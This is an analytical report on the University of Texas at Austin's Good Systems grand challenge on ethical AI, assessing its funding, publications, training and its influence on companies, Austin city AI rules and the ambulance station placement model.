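# Good Systems at UT Austin: output, influence and assessments

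## What is Good Systems, and what did it set out to do?

Good Systems is an eight-year research programme on ethical artificial intelligence (AI) at the University of Texas at Austin (UT Austin). It began in September 2019 and ends with the 2026–27 academic year. Its computer scientists and engineers work with architects, journalism scholars, nursing researchers and literary critics, on the premise that the people, institutions and rules around an AI system shape its effects as much as the code does. Scholars call this a sociotechnical approach. In 2025 the programme had 147 active researchers in 28 departments, according to its *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report* (2025).

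UT Austin calls Good Systems a "grand challenge", a university programme that gathers researchers from many fields to work on one large social problem for a fixed number of years. Nearly 20 universities ran such programmes by February 2018, as Scientific American's *How Universities Are Tackling Society's Grand Challenges* reported, and some had target dates. The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) set out in 2015 to halve depression by 2050 and to end it by the close of the century. UCLA has since closed its umbrella programme. It turned its two challenges, on depression and on a sustainable Los Angeles, into separate departments and does not intend to launch new challenges in the near future, according to UCLA Grand Challenges.

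### From Bridging Barriers to the launch

UT Austin's version of the format was Bridging Barriers, an initiative that President Gregory Fenves announced in 2016. The office of the vice president for research asked the faculty for concept papers on challenges that inspired them, rather than choosing a problem itself. It received 125 papers from 830 authors in 16 schools and colleges, according to UT Austin News' *Discovery Across Disciplines* (2017). Jennifer Lyon Gardner, an assistant vice president for research, led the sorting. She avoided grouping the papers by subject because that would have put all the health papers together and restored the old divisions between departments. The sorting produced six themes, including Good Systems, each backed by at least 25 papers and a few hundred researchers.

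According to *Bridging Barriers*, from UT's Cockrell School of Engineering, the programme differs from other grand challenges because UT researchers and their graduate students designed it alone. The drawback of this method was that Good Systems had a broad theme, since it had to include a few hundred people from many departments.

Teams then submitted research plans, and the university launched three. The first was Planet Texas 2050, on how the state can withstand climate change and rapid growth. UT Austin News' *Future of Texas is Focus of New Research Challenge* (2017) announced that its research was due to start in early 2018. The second was Whole Communities–Whole Health, on the health of families in Central Texas. Good Systems, the third and last, launched on September 20, 2019, according to UT Austin School of Architecture's *Good Systems Grand Challenge Launched*.

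Its founding chair was Kenneth Fleischmann, a professor in the School of Information. He gave The Daily Texan, the student newspaper, the example of software that predicts which offenders will commit another crime, and whose algorithms carried over racial bias from historical data. He also said that developers face few checks, since anyone who wants to release a new app needs only Apple's approval. In an essay that autumn, which Good Systems' *Annual Report 2020* (2020) quotes, he called a narrow focus on AI's capabilities "ethically irresponsible".

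### What counts as a good system

The programme uses "good systems" as a technical term, which it defined in 2020 as socially beneficial AI-based technologies that their makers develop according to "broadly accepted values". Good Systems' *Annual Report 2021* (2021) kept both the definition and the list of values. The wording had changed by Good Systems' *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2024), and it changed again a year later.

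| Annual report | What a good system is | Values named |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 | A socially beneficial AI-based technology | Transparency, agency, trust, equality, justice |
| 2024 | A socially beneficial human-AI partnership | Agency, equity, trust, transparency, democracy, justice |
| 2025 | A human-AI partnership | Agency, trust, transparency, an "open and participatory society" |

The 2024 definition includes the words "equity", "democracy" and "justice", but the 2025 one does not. Good Systems gave no reason where it introduced the new wording. The phrase "open and participatory society" may stand in for democracy, but nothing in the 2025 sentence clearly replaces equity or justice. Equity still appears elsewhere in the same document. One of the programme's main projects that year had "Racial Equity" in its title, and Good Systems described research on how city employees pursue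 equity goals.

The original definition has posed a harder problem since 2020. It relies on values that society broadly accepts, but Good Systems wrote in the same report that values differ between individuals and groups and change over time. Someone therefore has to find out which values people share about a given system and decide what to do where values conflict. Good Systems treated this as a research question. It divided its work into three tasks (define, evaluate and build) and explained them to the faculty in its *RFP*, a March 2020 request for proposals.

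Defining good AI means asking what would make a system good, given that people disagree. One of the first projects, Bad AI & Beyond, looked instead at how films, television and fiction shape people's idea of bad AI. Sam Baker of the English department worked on it with colleagues from film studies and computer science. They ran focus groups and surveyed 1,000 students, most of whom found the portrayals unrealistic and had little fear of machines taking over the planet.

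Evaluating a particular system means judging whether it is good, taking into account the values of the people it affects. A first-year team interviewed Black and Latinx children aged 8 to 12 about digital assistants such as Siri and Alexa. The researchers looked at the assistants' voices, typically those of white women, and at how well the software handled culturally specific questions about race and racism. They intended to share the findings with developers.

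Building covers prototypes, testing venues and protocols. Scott Niekum, Ravi Srinivasan and Peter Stone worked on imitation learning, in which a robot learns a task from a person's demonstration. They argued that most AI research concerns the best or average case, and that average performance is not good enough for a self-driving car. Their algorithm accounts for uncertainty and risk and can outperform the human demonstrator. By the 2020 report, they had tested it in simulation and moved on to a real robot.

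The third task, building, was the least consistently defined. In the request for proposals it meant making and testing systems, but in the annual report for the same year, Good Systems described it mainly as new ways of teaching design to the future workforce.

### The goals of 2020 and 2021

The largest goal was to "systematize a way of designing AI technology that meets society's needs and values". Good Systems wanted methods that others could repeat across industries. The second goal was a framework for judging whether an AI system is good that academia and industry would accept and widely adopt. Good Systems said such a framework could be a "critical starting point" for assessing new and existing technologies.

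In 2020, Good Systems had four strategic areas alongside these two aims. The first was research on partnerships between humans and machines. The second, called "Starting at home", was to develop frameworks and good practice for the agencies and companies that use AI, beginning locally. The third was to make UT Austin a training centre for public interest technologists, people who apply technical skill to public problems. The fourth was to improve citizens' understanding of how to use, legislate and regulate AI.

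A year later, Good Systems kept its design goal but put more emphasis on harm. Researchers would first evaluate the damage AI can do, then help develop and test work that supports ethical partnerships with machines. Good Systems said a top priority was to change the habit of adopting technologies before considering their consequences. Looking back on its launch, it summarized its aims as reducing AI's harms, using AI for the common good and building human values into AI development.

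Outsiders can check whether people beyond UT Austin use a framework or design method from Good Systems. It is harder to check whether eight years of research in Texas made AI less harmful, because almost no evidence could settle that. Good Systems also set no number or date for this goal, whereas UCLA had set both for its goal on depression.

### From one-year projects to six core projects

Good Systems began by funding small, short projects. In its first year it gave ten projects $100,000 each, The Daily Texan reported. For the second year it offered three sizes of grant: up to $50,000 to continue a first-year project, up to $100,000 for a new partnership or team, and up to $200,000 for a project with a partner in Austin's city government. The executive team strongly favoured proposals that crossed the humanities, the social sciences and technical fields, and it wanted every applicant to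 have a plan for winning outside funding. Eleven projects began in September 2020, seven of them with the City of Austin.

One year is short for research that has to start by getting a philosopher and a roboticist to understand each other. In September 2021 Good Systems launched six core research projects, which Junfeng Jiao, an architecture professor and the chair at the time, expected to span six years. They grew partly out of eight focus areas, among them surveillance, disinformation and the future of work, around which researchers had gathered the year before. Three of the projects have since changed their titles. Under their current names, and going by what Good Systems wrote at the launch, they are:

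- **Designing AI to Advance Racial Equity** studies racial disparities in AI systems and designs remedies in public safety, transportation and health.
- **Being Watched: Embedding Ethics in Public Cameras** investigates whether people accept public cameras and develops privacy protections such as the blurring of faces.
- **Designing Responsible AI Technologies to Protect Information Integrity** examines how false information arises and spreads, and builds tools against it.
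- **A Good System for Smart Cities** links scattered city datasets to predict how a new transit line, for example, would affect access to housing, jobs and services.
- **Living and Working with Robots** builds service robots and studies them in the places where people will meet them, starting with campus libraries.
- **Smart Hand Tools: Building the Future of Work with Ethical AI** puts sensing and AI into hand tools, so that skilled workers get feedback on a task and keep doing it themselves.

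The hand tools are a good example of values changing a design. The team first planned to build the AI into the tool itself. Fleischmann recalled in *'We Chose the Right Problem'*, an August 2026 Good Systems interview, that the question of who owns the data then came up in the team's research with users. Workers in logistics already carry phones that can record the length of their bathroom breaks. Since employers usually supply the tools, the team turned to an attachment that a worker could own and control. Good Systems had given a simpler reason in 2025, which was that a sensor unit that fits any drill or saw has more uses than one inside a single tool. Both reasons may be true, though the ethical one is the project leader's later recollection.

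In January 2026 Good Systems returned to small grants, now alongside the core projects. Its call for seed proposals drew 48 submissions. It funded six teams, with 24 researchers from 10 colleges, schools and units, according to *Changing of the Chairs* (Fleischmann and Bhat, 2026). Each team gets up to $50,000 for one year, half the 2019 amount, and should use it to build towards outside funding, according to *iSchool Professors Smith, Huff, and Ding Awarded Good Systems Seed Grants* (UT Austin iSchool, 2026). One project listed in Good Systems' *Seed Grant Projects* pairs "ancestral intelligence" with artificial intelligence to reduce flood damage. Another, which UT Austin lists under biomedical engineer Edward Castillo, applies AI to the lung disease COPD.

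### What the university paid

UT Austin has not published a total for its own spending on Good Systems. In conference slides, UT Austin (2021) planned internal funding of $10 million for each grand challenge over eight to ten years, or $1 million to $1.25 million a year. The university also promised help with grant proposals, fundraising, events, publicity and outside partners, but gave no dollar value for this help.

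The published grants account for at most about $3.1 million of the planned $10 million. The ten first-year projects received $100,000 each, or $1 million in total. The eleven second-year projects received at most $1.8 million, assuming $200,000 for each of the seven with the city and $100,000 for each of the other four. Six seed grants add no more than $300,000. This total excludes the core projects, which have run for five years and have presumably taken the largest share. Without their budgets, nobody outside the university can work out how much it spent per paper, prototype or trained student.

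### The final year and Good Systems 2.0

Chandra Bhat, a transportation engineer who helped found the programme, succeeded Fleischmann as chair for 2026–27. In his opening letter, he said he aimed to see research through to results, widen the reach of the seed projects and make the programme's scholarship useful in practice, policy and education.

Plans for the next phase are still vague. Fleischmann now calls the eight years "Good Systems 1.0" and says that the team is working on a "Good Systems 2.0", but in the August interview he left its form open. The nearest thing to a plan is on the web page *Industry & Community Partnerships*, where Good Systems invites companies and donors to support a lasting interdisciplinary centre for AI ethics at UT Austin. The centre would continue existing projects and start new ones, teach students, inform policy from the city to the federal level and help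 bring AI systems and start-ups to market. The page gives no budget or opening date.

The founders of Bridging Barriers also said they did not want a permanent centre. Dan Jaffe, then vice president for research, told UT Austin News in 2017 that Bridging Barriers was "not an institute." Each project was supposed to end within five to ten years.

In September 2026, UT Austin launched a $30 million Center for Human and Robot Co-Adaptation, which brings together researchers from six universities to study how people and robots learn from one another. Good Systems reported the launch on its news page without presenting the center as its successor. Its headlines up to mid-October included no further news about 2.0.

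## What did the grand-challenge model yield in papers, grants and trained researchers?

Good Systems counted 162 publications from September 2021 to August 2025 that credit its support. By August 2025, its researchers had won more than $21 million in funding from outside the university. The programme reported between 55 and 86 student researchers in each reporting period. It compiles all these figures itself by fiscal year (FY), which runs from September to August and is named for the year it ends. It also publishes lists of its papers and awards, so outsiders can check the totals, and some of the totals need correcting.

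### Papers

The programme's main measure is the "acknowledged work", a publication that formally credits Good Systems for support. Its first two reports used a broader count. In 2020, Good Systems listed 36 works by its researchers and put an asterisk beside the six that acknowledged its financial support. The works without an asterisk include an overview of forty years of articles in a transport journal and a study of speeding by professional drivers in Hong Kong.

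The asterisk has the opposite meaning in Good Systems' *Fiscal Years 2022 and 2023 Biennial Report* and the two later reports. It marks works that do not credit the programme but that Good Systems verified as outputs of its projects.

| Period | Works listed | Acknowledged works |
|---|---|---|
| FY2020 | 36 | 6 |
| FY2021 | 60 | 10 of the first 37 |
| FY2022 and FY2023 | 85 | 71 |
| FY2024 | 48 | 44 |
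| FY2025 | 54 | 47 |

The headline figures are therefore not directly comparable. Good Systems advertised 59 scholarly works for FY2021 (its list gives 60) and 44 for FY2024, but the FY2024 figure counts only works that acknowledged the programme, while the FY2021 figure counts all works. If the whole 2021 list follows the pattern of its first 37 entries, about 16 of the 60 works acknowledged the programme, so the number that did so probably rose between the two years. Some of that rise may reflect more consistent acknowledgement rather than more research.

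The total of 162 is also slightly too high. Nine papers from around the turn of the fiscal year count in both FY2024 and FY2025, and a review of ethics in smart cities appears twice in the biennial list. Without these repeats, the total is 152. A few other entries are probably two versions of one paper, such as a simulation of fire and smoke that appears as a preprint and, a year later, as a journal article. That leaves about 150 separate works, including three datasets.

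A few people wrote a large share of the acknowledged works. Junfeng Jiao, who leads the smart cities project, co-wrote 11 of the 44 in FY2024, and the roboticist Peter Stone co-wrote another five. The programme had 140 active researchers that year, or about three for each acknowledged work. Most of these researchers presumably also published work unrelated to Good Systems.

An acknowledgement records that a paper's authors credited Good Systems with support. It does not show that the paper is about AI, or that the authors needed the programme to write it. The 71 works of that period include a study of the genetics and evolution of the human skeleton, published in Science in July 2023. Good Systems did not explain what the study has to do with ethical AI. The FY2025 list includes an article in Victorian Studies on Rudyard Kipling, "imperial ignorance" and the management of information, by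 Jacob Romanow of the English department, who belongs to the robots project. Both may be good scholarship, and a programme that recruits literary critics can expect to support work like Romanow's.

The measure also misses relevant work. The seven unacknowledged outputs of FY2025 include guidelines for evaluating how robots move among people and a report on AI in clinics for poor and rural Texans, for which researchers surveyed and interviewed more than 200 practitioners. In 2024, Greg Durrett and Jessy Li won an Outstanding Paper Award at a leading language-processing conference for QSalience, an AI tool. Good Systems celebrated the award but left the paper out of the publication list in the same report.

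Paper prizes are among the few outside judgements of quality. Maria De-Arteaga, who studies machine learning in the business school, received a Best Paper Honorable Mention at the main conference on human-computer interaction, and the computer scientist Brad Knox won an outstanding paper award at the Reinforcement Learning Conference. Each prize reflects well on one paper and its authors, but is much weaker evidence about the quality of the other 150 papers.

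Some of the results are modest but useful to people who build such systems. The hand tools team developed four machine-learning methods for judging how skilfully a person uses a rotary tool. All four could tell novices from experts, but they had trouble ranking the experts, whose performance varied less. Another team interviewed 36 employees in 10 departments of an American city government and found that the employees lacked the tools, data and organisational support needed to pursue equity goals.

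### Outside money

Good Systems defines external funding as grants, gifts and awards from outside the university that directly support its mission. The running total of this funding has grown in every report.

| End of period | Total to date | Rise since last figure | Awards listed for the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2020 | $1.9 million | – | $1.91 million |
| FY2021 | $7.5 million | $5.6 million | – |
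| FY2023 | $18.2 million | $10.7 million | $8.25 million |
| FY2024 | $19.5 million | $1.3 million | $1.64 million |
| FY2025 | $21 million | $1.5 million | $2.63 million |

Two National Science Foundation (NSF) grants in August 2021, worth $3 million and $1 million, would account for most of the FY2021 rise. The total then grew by about $2.4 million more than the listed awards in FY2022 and FY2023, and by less than the listed awards in each of the next two years.

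Good Systems does not explain the differences. Rounding could account for most of the last one, because "more than $21 million" might mean almost $22 million, but not for the $2.4 million difference. Over all four years, the total rose by $13.5 million and the listed awards add up to $12.5 million, so the overall figure is roughly right even though the yearly ones are unreliable.

The starting figure of $1.9 million covers awards from FY2019 and FY2020. FY2019 ended before Good Systems launched, so some of that money may predate the programme.

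In both 2020 and 2021, Good Systems said it had "contributed its expertise" to more than $22.5 million of other externally funded projects and centres at the university. One was the NSF's Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning, for which Good Systems leaders designed the ethics plan. That is a real contribution, but the institute mainly develops new classes of algorithms. Adding the $22.5 million to the $21 million would credit Good Systems with money that other people won for other purposes. The larger figure does not appear in the highlights of later reports.

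A few large awards also account for much of the money. In each reporting period since FY2022, the biggest grant made up between 44% and 61% of the listed sum. The NSF supplied seven of the 18 awards in FY2022 and FY2023, and 63% of the money, but does not appear in the lists for FY2024 or FY2025. In FY2025, $1.37 million from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and $885,000 from Open Philanthropy for alignment research made up 86% of the total.

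### Which grants might have come anyway?

The $21 million is about twice the $10 million that the university planned to spend on Good Systems. The programme probably did not cause all of it, because university researchers apply for grants whether or not they belong to a grand challenge. Of the 31 awards listed since FY2022, 30 appear under the names of individual researchers. Many applicants also had help from the research development staff of the vice president for research, whose job is to support such proposals.

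The exception is a $1 million gift to Good Systems itself from MITRE, a nonprofit research corporation. The gift paid for more faculty, researchers and students across the six core projects, and MITRE could hardly have made it if the programme had not existed. A $250,000 award from Meta has "Good Systems" in its title. The $1 million NSF grant of 2021 paid for a transport hub in Georgian Acres, an Austin neighbourhood with poor public transport. Good Systems attributes that project to collaborations formed in its earlier projects, and makes similar claims for the traineeship and robot grants described below.

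These five awards add up to about $8.9 million, or roughly two-fifths of the $21 million. This is a rough estimate of the money with a documented link to the programme, and for three of the five the evidence is Good Systems' own account. The programme may have caused less funding than this, because the same researchers might have found one another without it.

A $450,000 Young Investigator Award from the Air Force, for research on robots that learn from demonstration, made up almost a quarter of the first $1.9 million. Awards of this kind back a researcher for their promise, which in this case did not depend on Good Systems.

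For most grants, it is unclear how much Good Systems contributed. Li's NIH grant, for example, is for safeguards on language models that simplify medical documents. A year earlier, she had co-written two papers on medical summaries and simplified text, both of which acknowledged Good Systems. The programme may have helped her develop the work that won the grant, but she is a linguist who studies how computers process language and could plausibly have applied without it.

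The programme's efforts also did not always lead to money. In April 2023, researchers from Good Systems and MITRE held a two-day workshop and came up with more than 150 project ideas. They narrowed these to 32 and formed nine teams, each with research goals and a funding strategy. No award from MITRE appears in the lists for the next two years, though the teams may have found other funders or continued without any.

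### From the robots project to a study of stress

Living and Working with Robots is the best-documented case of internal support leading to an outside grant and then to a published result. Soon after the project began in September 2021, team members started studying how people react to four-legged robots. In a 2022 workshop paper, for example, they examined how a leash affects people's perceptions of such a robot.

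The same year the NSF awarded the team $3.6 million for "Community-Embedded Robots", the largest grant on any of the lists since FY2022. The team planned to deploy a network of robots on campus and study how to create, operate and maintain such a network while adapting to the people around it. The aerospace engineer Luis Sentis leads the project. His co-leaders are Keri Stephens from communication studies, Elliott Hauser from the School of Information, and the computer scientists Joydeep Biswas and Justin Hart. The grant also involves partners at Huston-Tillotson University. All five leaders belonged to the Good Systems robots team. The grant is good evidence that the programme mattered, because the proposal needed both engineers and social scientists and Good Systems had already put them on one project.

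Sentis and Stephens then worked with four colleagues, including the engineer Ryan Gupta, to study human stress around mobile four-legged robots in realistic indoor settings. Participants interacted with the robots in some encounters and only shared the space with them in others. The researchers recorded participants' physiological responses and asked how stressed they felt. Using both measures is sensible because people do not always notice or admit their own stress.

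Participants were more stressed during the encounters, especially when they met several robots or the robots were moving. According to Good Systems, people could tolerate brief unpredictability, but repeated or prolonged surprises raised their stress. Designers could, for instance, make a robot's path easier to anticipate or limit how many robots share a corridor.

The team presented the paper in 2024 at RO-MAN, an international conference on communication between robots and people. Good Systems described it as among the first to track people's bodily responses in real time as they encountered robots in lifelike settings. Its summary gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the effect, so readers cannot judge from it how far the result would hold for other people and places. The study also measured encounters, whereas the grant was meant to fund research on long-term deployments,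 in which people may get used to a robot or come to dislike it.

Two of the grant's leaders co-wrote the study, and Good Systems presents it as work of the robots project but does not state in its reports which funds paid for the experiment. The paper is also one of the nine counted in the totals for both FY2024 and FY2025.

### Students, trainees and courses

Emily Norman, a doctoral student in communication who co-authored the stress study, was one of many students who did research for the programme. Good Systems reported 55 undergraduate and graduate student researchers for FY2022 and FY2023, 86 for FY2024 and 75 for FY2025. Adding these figures would not give the number of people trained, because a doctoral student can appear in several of them. Good Systems also did not state in its reports how much a student had to do to be counted.

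The most structured training came from the Convergent, Responsible, and Ethical AI Training Experience, a graduate traineeship that the NSF funded with a $3 million grant in August 2021. Faculty from Good Systems and Texas Robotics developed the program, and Jiao directs it. Trainees take interdisciplinary courses, do research under faculty mentors, receive professional development, and complete internships and public service. By FY2024 Good Systems reported 14 trainees in several disciplines, but it is unclear whether these were everyone who had joined by then or only those enrolled that year.

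At least two trainees became productive researchers while still at the university. Chelsea Collier was lead author of four acknowledged papers in FY2024, all with the group behind the hand tools. Connor Phillips worked with Jiao on the review of smart-city ethics and later tested AI art tools for urban design. Good Systems chose to feature both, so they may not be typical.

Courses reached more people. Faculty used the traineeship to create a graduate portfolio programme in ethical AI, open to students from across the university. Kenneth Fleischmann, the founding chair, developed "Ethics in AI", the only required course in UT Austin's online master's degree in artificial intelligence. Because it is required, the course may be Good Systems' most durable effect on teaching. The reports do not include the number of students who have taken it.

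In autumn 2023 Good Systems and the computer science department also introduced "The Essentials of AI for Life and Society", a one-credit course open to all students, faculty and staff. Several hundred people took it, and the university planned a three-credit version for the following autumn. Such a course teaches the basics to many people but does not train specialists as a traineeship does.

Good Systems set out to make UT Austin a training centre for public interest technologists. It helped the university become one of 21 charter members of the Public Interest Technology University Network, which foundations and the think tank New America launched in 2019. In March 2020 it used a $90,000 grant to hold a conference on preparing undergraduates for public and nonprofit careers. People from 30 universities and colleges attended. The network then funded a fellowship programme for faculty.

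Whether students went on to such careers is harder to establish. The reports for FY2022 to FY2025 contain no figures on former students' jobs. The 2020 report profiled two early-career researchers, and later publications give some idea of what they did next. Tina Lassiter, a master's student, joined the study of AI in popular media and interned at KUNGFU.AI, an Austin technology company. She said that Good Systems had introduced her to a career path she would never have considered. In 2025 she was still at the School of Information, where she co-wrote a study of smart tools and skilled workers. Tara Zimmerman, then a postdoctoral fellow studying misinformation, later co-wrote papers on services for homeless people. Both cases show that the programme kept people in research for a while, but not that it achieved its larger aim of supplying industry or government with ethically trained technologists.

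### How observers judge the model

The reports for FY2022 to FY2025 cite no independent evaluation of Good Systems. Outside reviewers accepted its papers and outside funders chose its proposals, but they assessed each paper or proposal separately. They did not have to decide whether an eight-year grand challenge produces more than the same researchers would have produced with ordinary grants. Answering that would require a comparison, for example with similar faculty who never joined or with the members' own work before 2019.

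The opinions that Good Systems has published come mostly from its partners. Will Griffin, then chief ethics officer of the AI company Hypergiant Industries, a listed partner, said in the 2020 report that the programme "sets a template for the future of higher education in an AI-driven world." Troy DeFrates, a former chair of the welding department at Austin Community College, said that the hand tools researchers had tried to understand how several instructors taught, not just one, and that the work had helped his students develop soft skills. DeFrates was not a neutral judge either, but he had worked closely with the team and could describe the collaboration first-hand.

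The closest thing to a study of the model is a set of interviews in which Jared Jensen, of the School of Journalism and Media, asked Good Systems researchers how they communicate and negotiate ethics in interdisciplinary teams. The interviews bear on the programme's central premise, that engineers and humanists will build better systems if they work together. Jensen presented early results at the International Communication Association conference in June 2025. Good Systems said the results would help other interdisciplinary teams deal with ethical issues, but its report for that year did not describe the findings. Jensen also led one of the programme's research themes while he conducted the interviews, so he had good access to his colleagues and studied them as an insider.

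## Have companies, cities and lawmakers used its work?

Companies, cities and lawmakers have used some of Good Systems' work, but most of them only asked for advice. The best example in business is MiniCheck, a fact-checking model that a company has turned into a commercial product. The best example in government is a 2024 Austin City Council resolution that includes two measures a Good Systems researcher had urged. There is much less evidence that the programme changed how public bodies work.

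This section separates four levels of influence, from lowest to highest: officials consult a researcher, they cite the researcher's work, the advice changes a text such as a law, or it changes what people do. Consultation shows that officials wanted advice, but not that they took it. The table gives the highest level that published evidence supports in each case.

| Case | Highest level | Main evidence |
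|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | Changed practice | The university reports a commercial version |
| Ambulance model | Consulted | A city analyst co-wrote the study; no record of adoption |
| Austin's 2024 AI resolution | Probably changed a text | A council aide's account |
| Training for Austin employees | Changed practice, on a small scale | More than 100 people attended; nobody has reported the effect on their work |
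| Texas House committee report | Cited | The university's account |
| Texas AI act of 2025 | Consulted | The programme chair's account |
| Federal consortium and European visit | Consulted | The university's account |

### MiniCheck

Language models often make claims that their source documents do not support. A model that summarizes a medical study, for example, may add a benefit that the researchers never found. MiniCheck assesses whether a given document supports a given claim, but not whether the document itself is true.

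Using a large model such as GPT-4 for this job gets expensive when a system has to check every sentence it writes. Liyan Tang, Philippe Laban and UT Austin computer scientist Greg Durrett trained a much smaller model instead. Their 2024 paper, *MiniCheck*, describes the model and credits Good Systems for support.

Their main problem was finding enough examples of subtle errors to train on, so they used GPT-4 to produce them. In one of their methods, GPT-4 split a claim into separate facts and, for each fact, wrote two sentences that supported it only when combined. It then wrote one document with both sentences and another with one left out. The two documents look alike, but only the first supports the claim. A model that learns from such pairs has to check each fact and combine information from different sentences.

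The researchers tested the model on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark they assembled from existing datasets. Their best version has 770 million parameters, which is small for a language model. It roughly matched GPT-4's accuracy at about one four-hundredth of the cost.

Bespoke Labs has since extended and commercialized MiniCheck, according to UT Austin's *Good Systems Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report*. Durrett's partnership with the company also led to Bespoke-MiniChart, a model that answers questions about charts. This counts as changed practice, because a company built a product on the research. But Durrett worked with the company himself, and the university gives no figures for customers or sales. The cost comparison is out of date, because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and developers can now use much cheaper and more capable models.

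### The ambulance model

In 2020, Good Systems researchers led by the mathematician Ngoc Tran began working with Austin-Travis County Emergency Medical Services on an algorithm for deciding where to station its ambulances. David Kulpanowski, an analyst at the ambulance service, joined the team because he could not write the algorithm alone. The team concluded that better placement would cut the average response time by 88 seconds.

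Ong, Kulpanowski and colleagues (2022), in *OpenEMS*, used records of 246,809 calls from 2019 and 2020. They divided the region into a grid and estimated the driving time between cells from OpenStreetMap, a free online map. Their program then works in two stages. It first assigns ambulances to stations, before it knows where calls will come from. It then draws samples of past calls and sends the ambulances to them, allowing each ambulance one call per period. A call that no ambulance can reach in time, usually within about 10 minutes, is a shortfall. The program looks for the placement with the fewest shortfalls on average:

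minimize (1/M) Σₘ Σⱼ zⱼₘ

subject to Σᵢ xᵢ ≤ n, Σⱼ yᵢⱼₘ ≤ xᵢ and zⱼₘ ≥ dⱼₘ − Σᵢ yᵢⱼₘ

Here xᵢ is the number of ambulances at station i, and n is the size of the fleet. In sample m, dⱼₘ is the number of calls from area j, yᵢⱼₘ is the number of ambulances that go there from station i, and zⱼₘ is the shortfall. M is the number of samples. The team also tried a "robust" version designed for the worst plausible demand, but it saved less time.

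To estimate the reduction in response time, the researchers simulated 12 batches of 1,000 calls with 40 ambulances. They used only weekday calls between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., when demand is highest. The simulated response time averaged 6.21 minutes, 88 seconds less than the 7.68-minute average reported by the ambulance service. The paper's abstract and UT Austin's *Optimize EMS Responses During Extreme Events* both state that the new placement would "increase" response time by this amount, but the results show a decrease.

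The 88-second figure therefore compares a simulation with real life. A fairer test would have run the existing placement through the same simulation. The team checked its estimated travel times against real trips. At first they were off by about 186 seconds on average, partly because ambulances with sirens can bypass traffic, but after an adjustment the average error was 2.4 seconds. That makes a large error in the average less likely.

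The simulation still varied much less than reality. It always sent the closest ambulance, and its batch averages stayed between 6.13 and 6.26 minutes, while the real ones ranged from 7.06 to 8.54. The actual saving could be well above or below 88 seconds.

The researchers also asked whether poorer neighbourhoods waited longer. They found that 19 social and economic variables did not improve their predictions of travel time, and concluded that such factors may not directly affect it. This is weak evidence of equal service, because even their best model reduced the prediction error by only about 2% compared with guessing the average for every neighbourhood.

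It is unclear whether Austin adopted the model. The team planned to simplify the code and then give it to the ambulance service, according to UT Austin's *An Algorithm for EMS Response* (2021). Kulpanowski called the collaboration "extremely positive" and recommended that every city department propose a project. The city also released the call records as Austin-Travis County EMS's *University of Texas Good Systems and ATCEMS incidents data*. The university's page on the project does not mention adoption. In May 2026, UT Austin wrote that the city was piloting "ambulance routing optimization", but did not name the software or who made it.

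The service's response times have worsened since the study. In October 2021, its ambulances met the required time on 93% of calls. In April 2025, they met it on fewer than 83%, and the service had missed its goals for years, according to Community Impact's *Some Austin Travis County ambulance service scaled down amid rising overtime costs* (2025). The service may never have used the model, so the drop does not show that the model failed.

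For comparison, Austin's city council unanimously passed a plan in 1980 that came from an ambulance study predating Good Systems. According to *Determining Emergency Medical Service Vehicle Deployment in Austin, Texas*, the plan saved $3.4 million in construction and $1.2 million a year in operating costs, and average response times fell even though calls increased.

### Austin's rules on AI

The City of Austin has been Good Systems' closest partner since 2020. The programme's clearest effect on policy came in 2024, when Sharon Strover, who leads the public cameras project, and Sherri Greenberg of the LBJ School of Public Affairs advised Council Member Vanessa Fuentes on a resolution about the city's use of AI. Fuentes and four colleagues sponsored it, according to the City of Austin's *February 15, 2024 Austin City Council Regular Meeting* (2024), and the council passed it unanimously.

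In UT Austin's *Good Systems, Great Policy* (2024), Amelia Casas, an adviser to council member Fuentes, said Strover was "really adamant that we needed an advisory committee" for oversight and community input, and also pressed for transparency. The resolution included both. Fuentes introduced it, so Casas was in a good position to know whose advice the office had heard.

The committee is better evidence of Strover's influence than the transparency principle, because it was a more specific proposal. Transparency might have been in the resolution anyway, since BG Blog's *City of Austin Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidelines* listed it among at least six principles in the draft, along with privacy, reliability and the reduction of bias. The committee also gave the programme a lasting channel to the city. Greenberg joined it, and Fleischmann recalled in the August 2026 interview that several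 Good Systems researchers had served on it.

When Fuentes presented the proposal, she also pointed to UT Austin's "Year of AI" as one reason the city could lead in the field, according to NewsNation's *Austin City Council to look at city's use of artificial intelligence*, a report by the local station KXAN. The "Year of AI" was a university-wide campaign, and Good Systems was one participant.

By late May 2024, city staff had acted on the resolution by producing basic guidelines for employees who use generative AI, but they were still working on rules for vendors, according to Austin Monitor's *City making progress in guidelines for generative AI technology* (2024).

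Austin City Council went further in its *Resolution No. 20250424-055* (2025), calling for annual audits with a public report and for human review of every use of AI. It also told the city manager to bar police reports and employment decisions that rely on AI alone, and promised to consult workers and their union before AI changes their jobs. The council gave the advisory committee a role in setting standards but did not name UT Austin or Good Systems. The members on the committee may have shaped some of these measures, but the text does not show who proposed them.

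The city has been slower to put the rules into practice. Kerrica Laake, its chief information officer, responded for city staff 11 weeks after the council's deadline in *Staff Response to Artificial Intelligence Resolution 20250424-055* (Laake, 2025). She wrote that her department would create a registry of the AI systems the city uses, revise its policies and research ways to monitor AI, but she did not report a completed audit.

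Laake expected that complying with the new Texas AI act would meet most of the council's requirements, but the act and the council's resolution treat discrimination differently. The act bans AI systems developed or deployed with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone do not prove intent. The council defined discriminatory bias by a tool's results and wanted the city to suspend any tool that showed such bias under its guidelines. The city could therefore obey the act and still fall short of the resolution.

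### Training city employees

In autumn 2024 the city chose Strover's team to develop AI training for its employees and paid $60,000 for the work. According to UT Austin's *Ethics First* (2026), the team ran two surveys, one of which reached about 1,500 employees, and held six workshops for more than 100 people. Some participants had never used AI, while others used it every day in ways the city had not necessarily approved.

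The workshops focused on ethics rather than prompt writing. Employees worked through tasks such as making an accessible park brochure or designing a community survey without reinforcing bias. They asked whom a tool might affect, what data it used and who would be responsible for mistakes. When employees said an example did not match their work, the team revised or dropped it.

In August 2025 the researchers gave the city a final report, "Ethical AI for the City of Austin". They also made a 10-part video series, which could reach many more employees than the workshops did. Strover later shared the findings with the GovAI Coalition, a network of cities that exchange tools and advice on AI.

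Michele Lau-Torres, the city's chief learning officer, worked closely with the team. She said that employees who see both the opportunities and the risks are "better equipped to make decisions that reflect our values". The city paid for this training and its staff took part, so the project went beyond consultation. Nobody has published a comparison of how employees used AI before and after the training, or how many have watched the videos.

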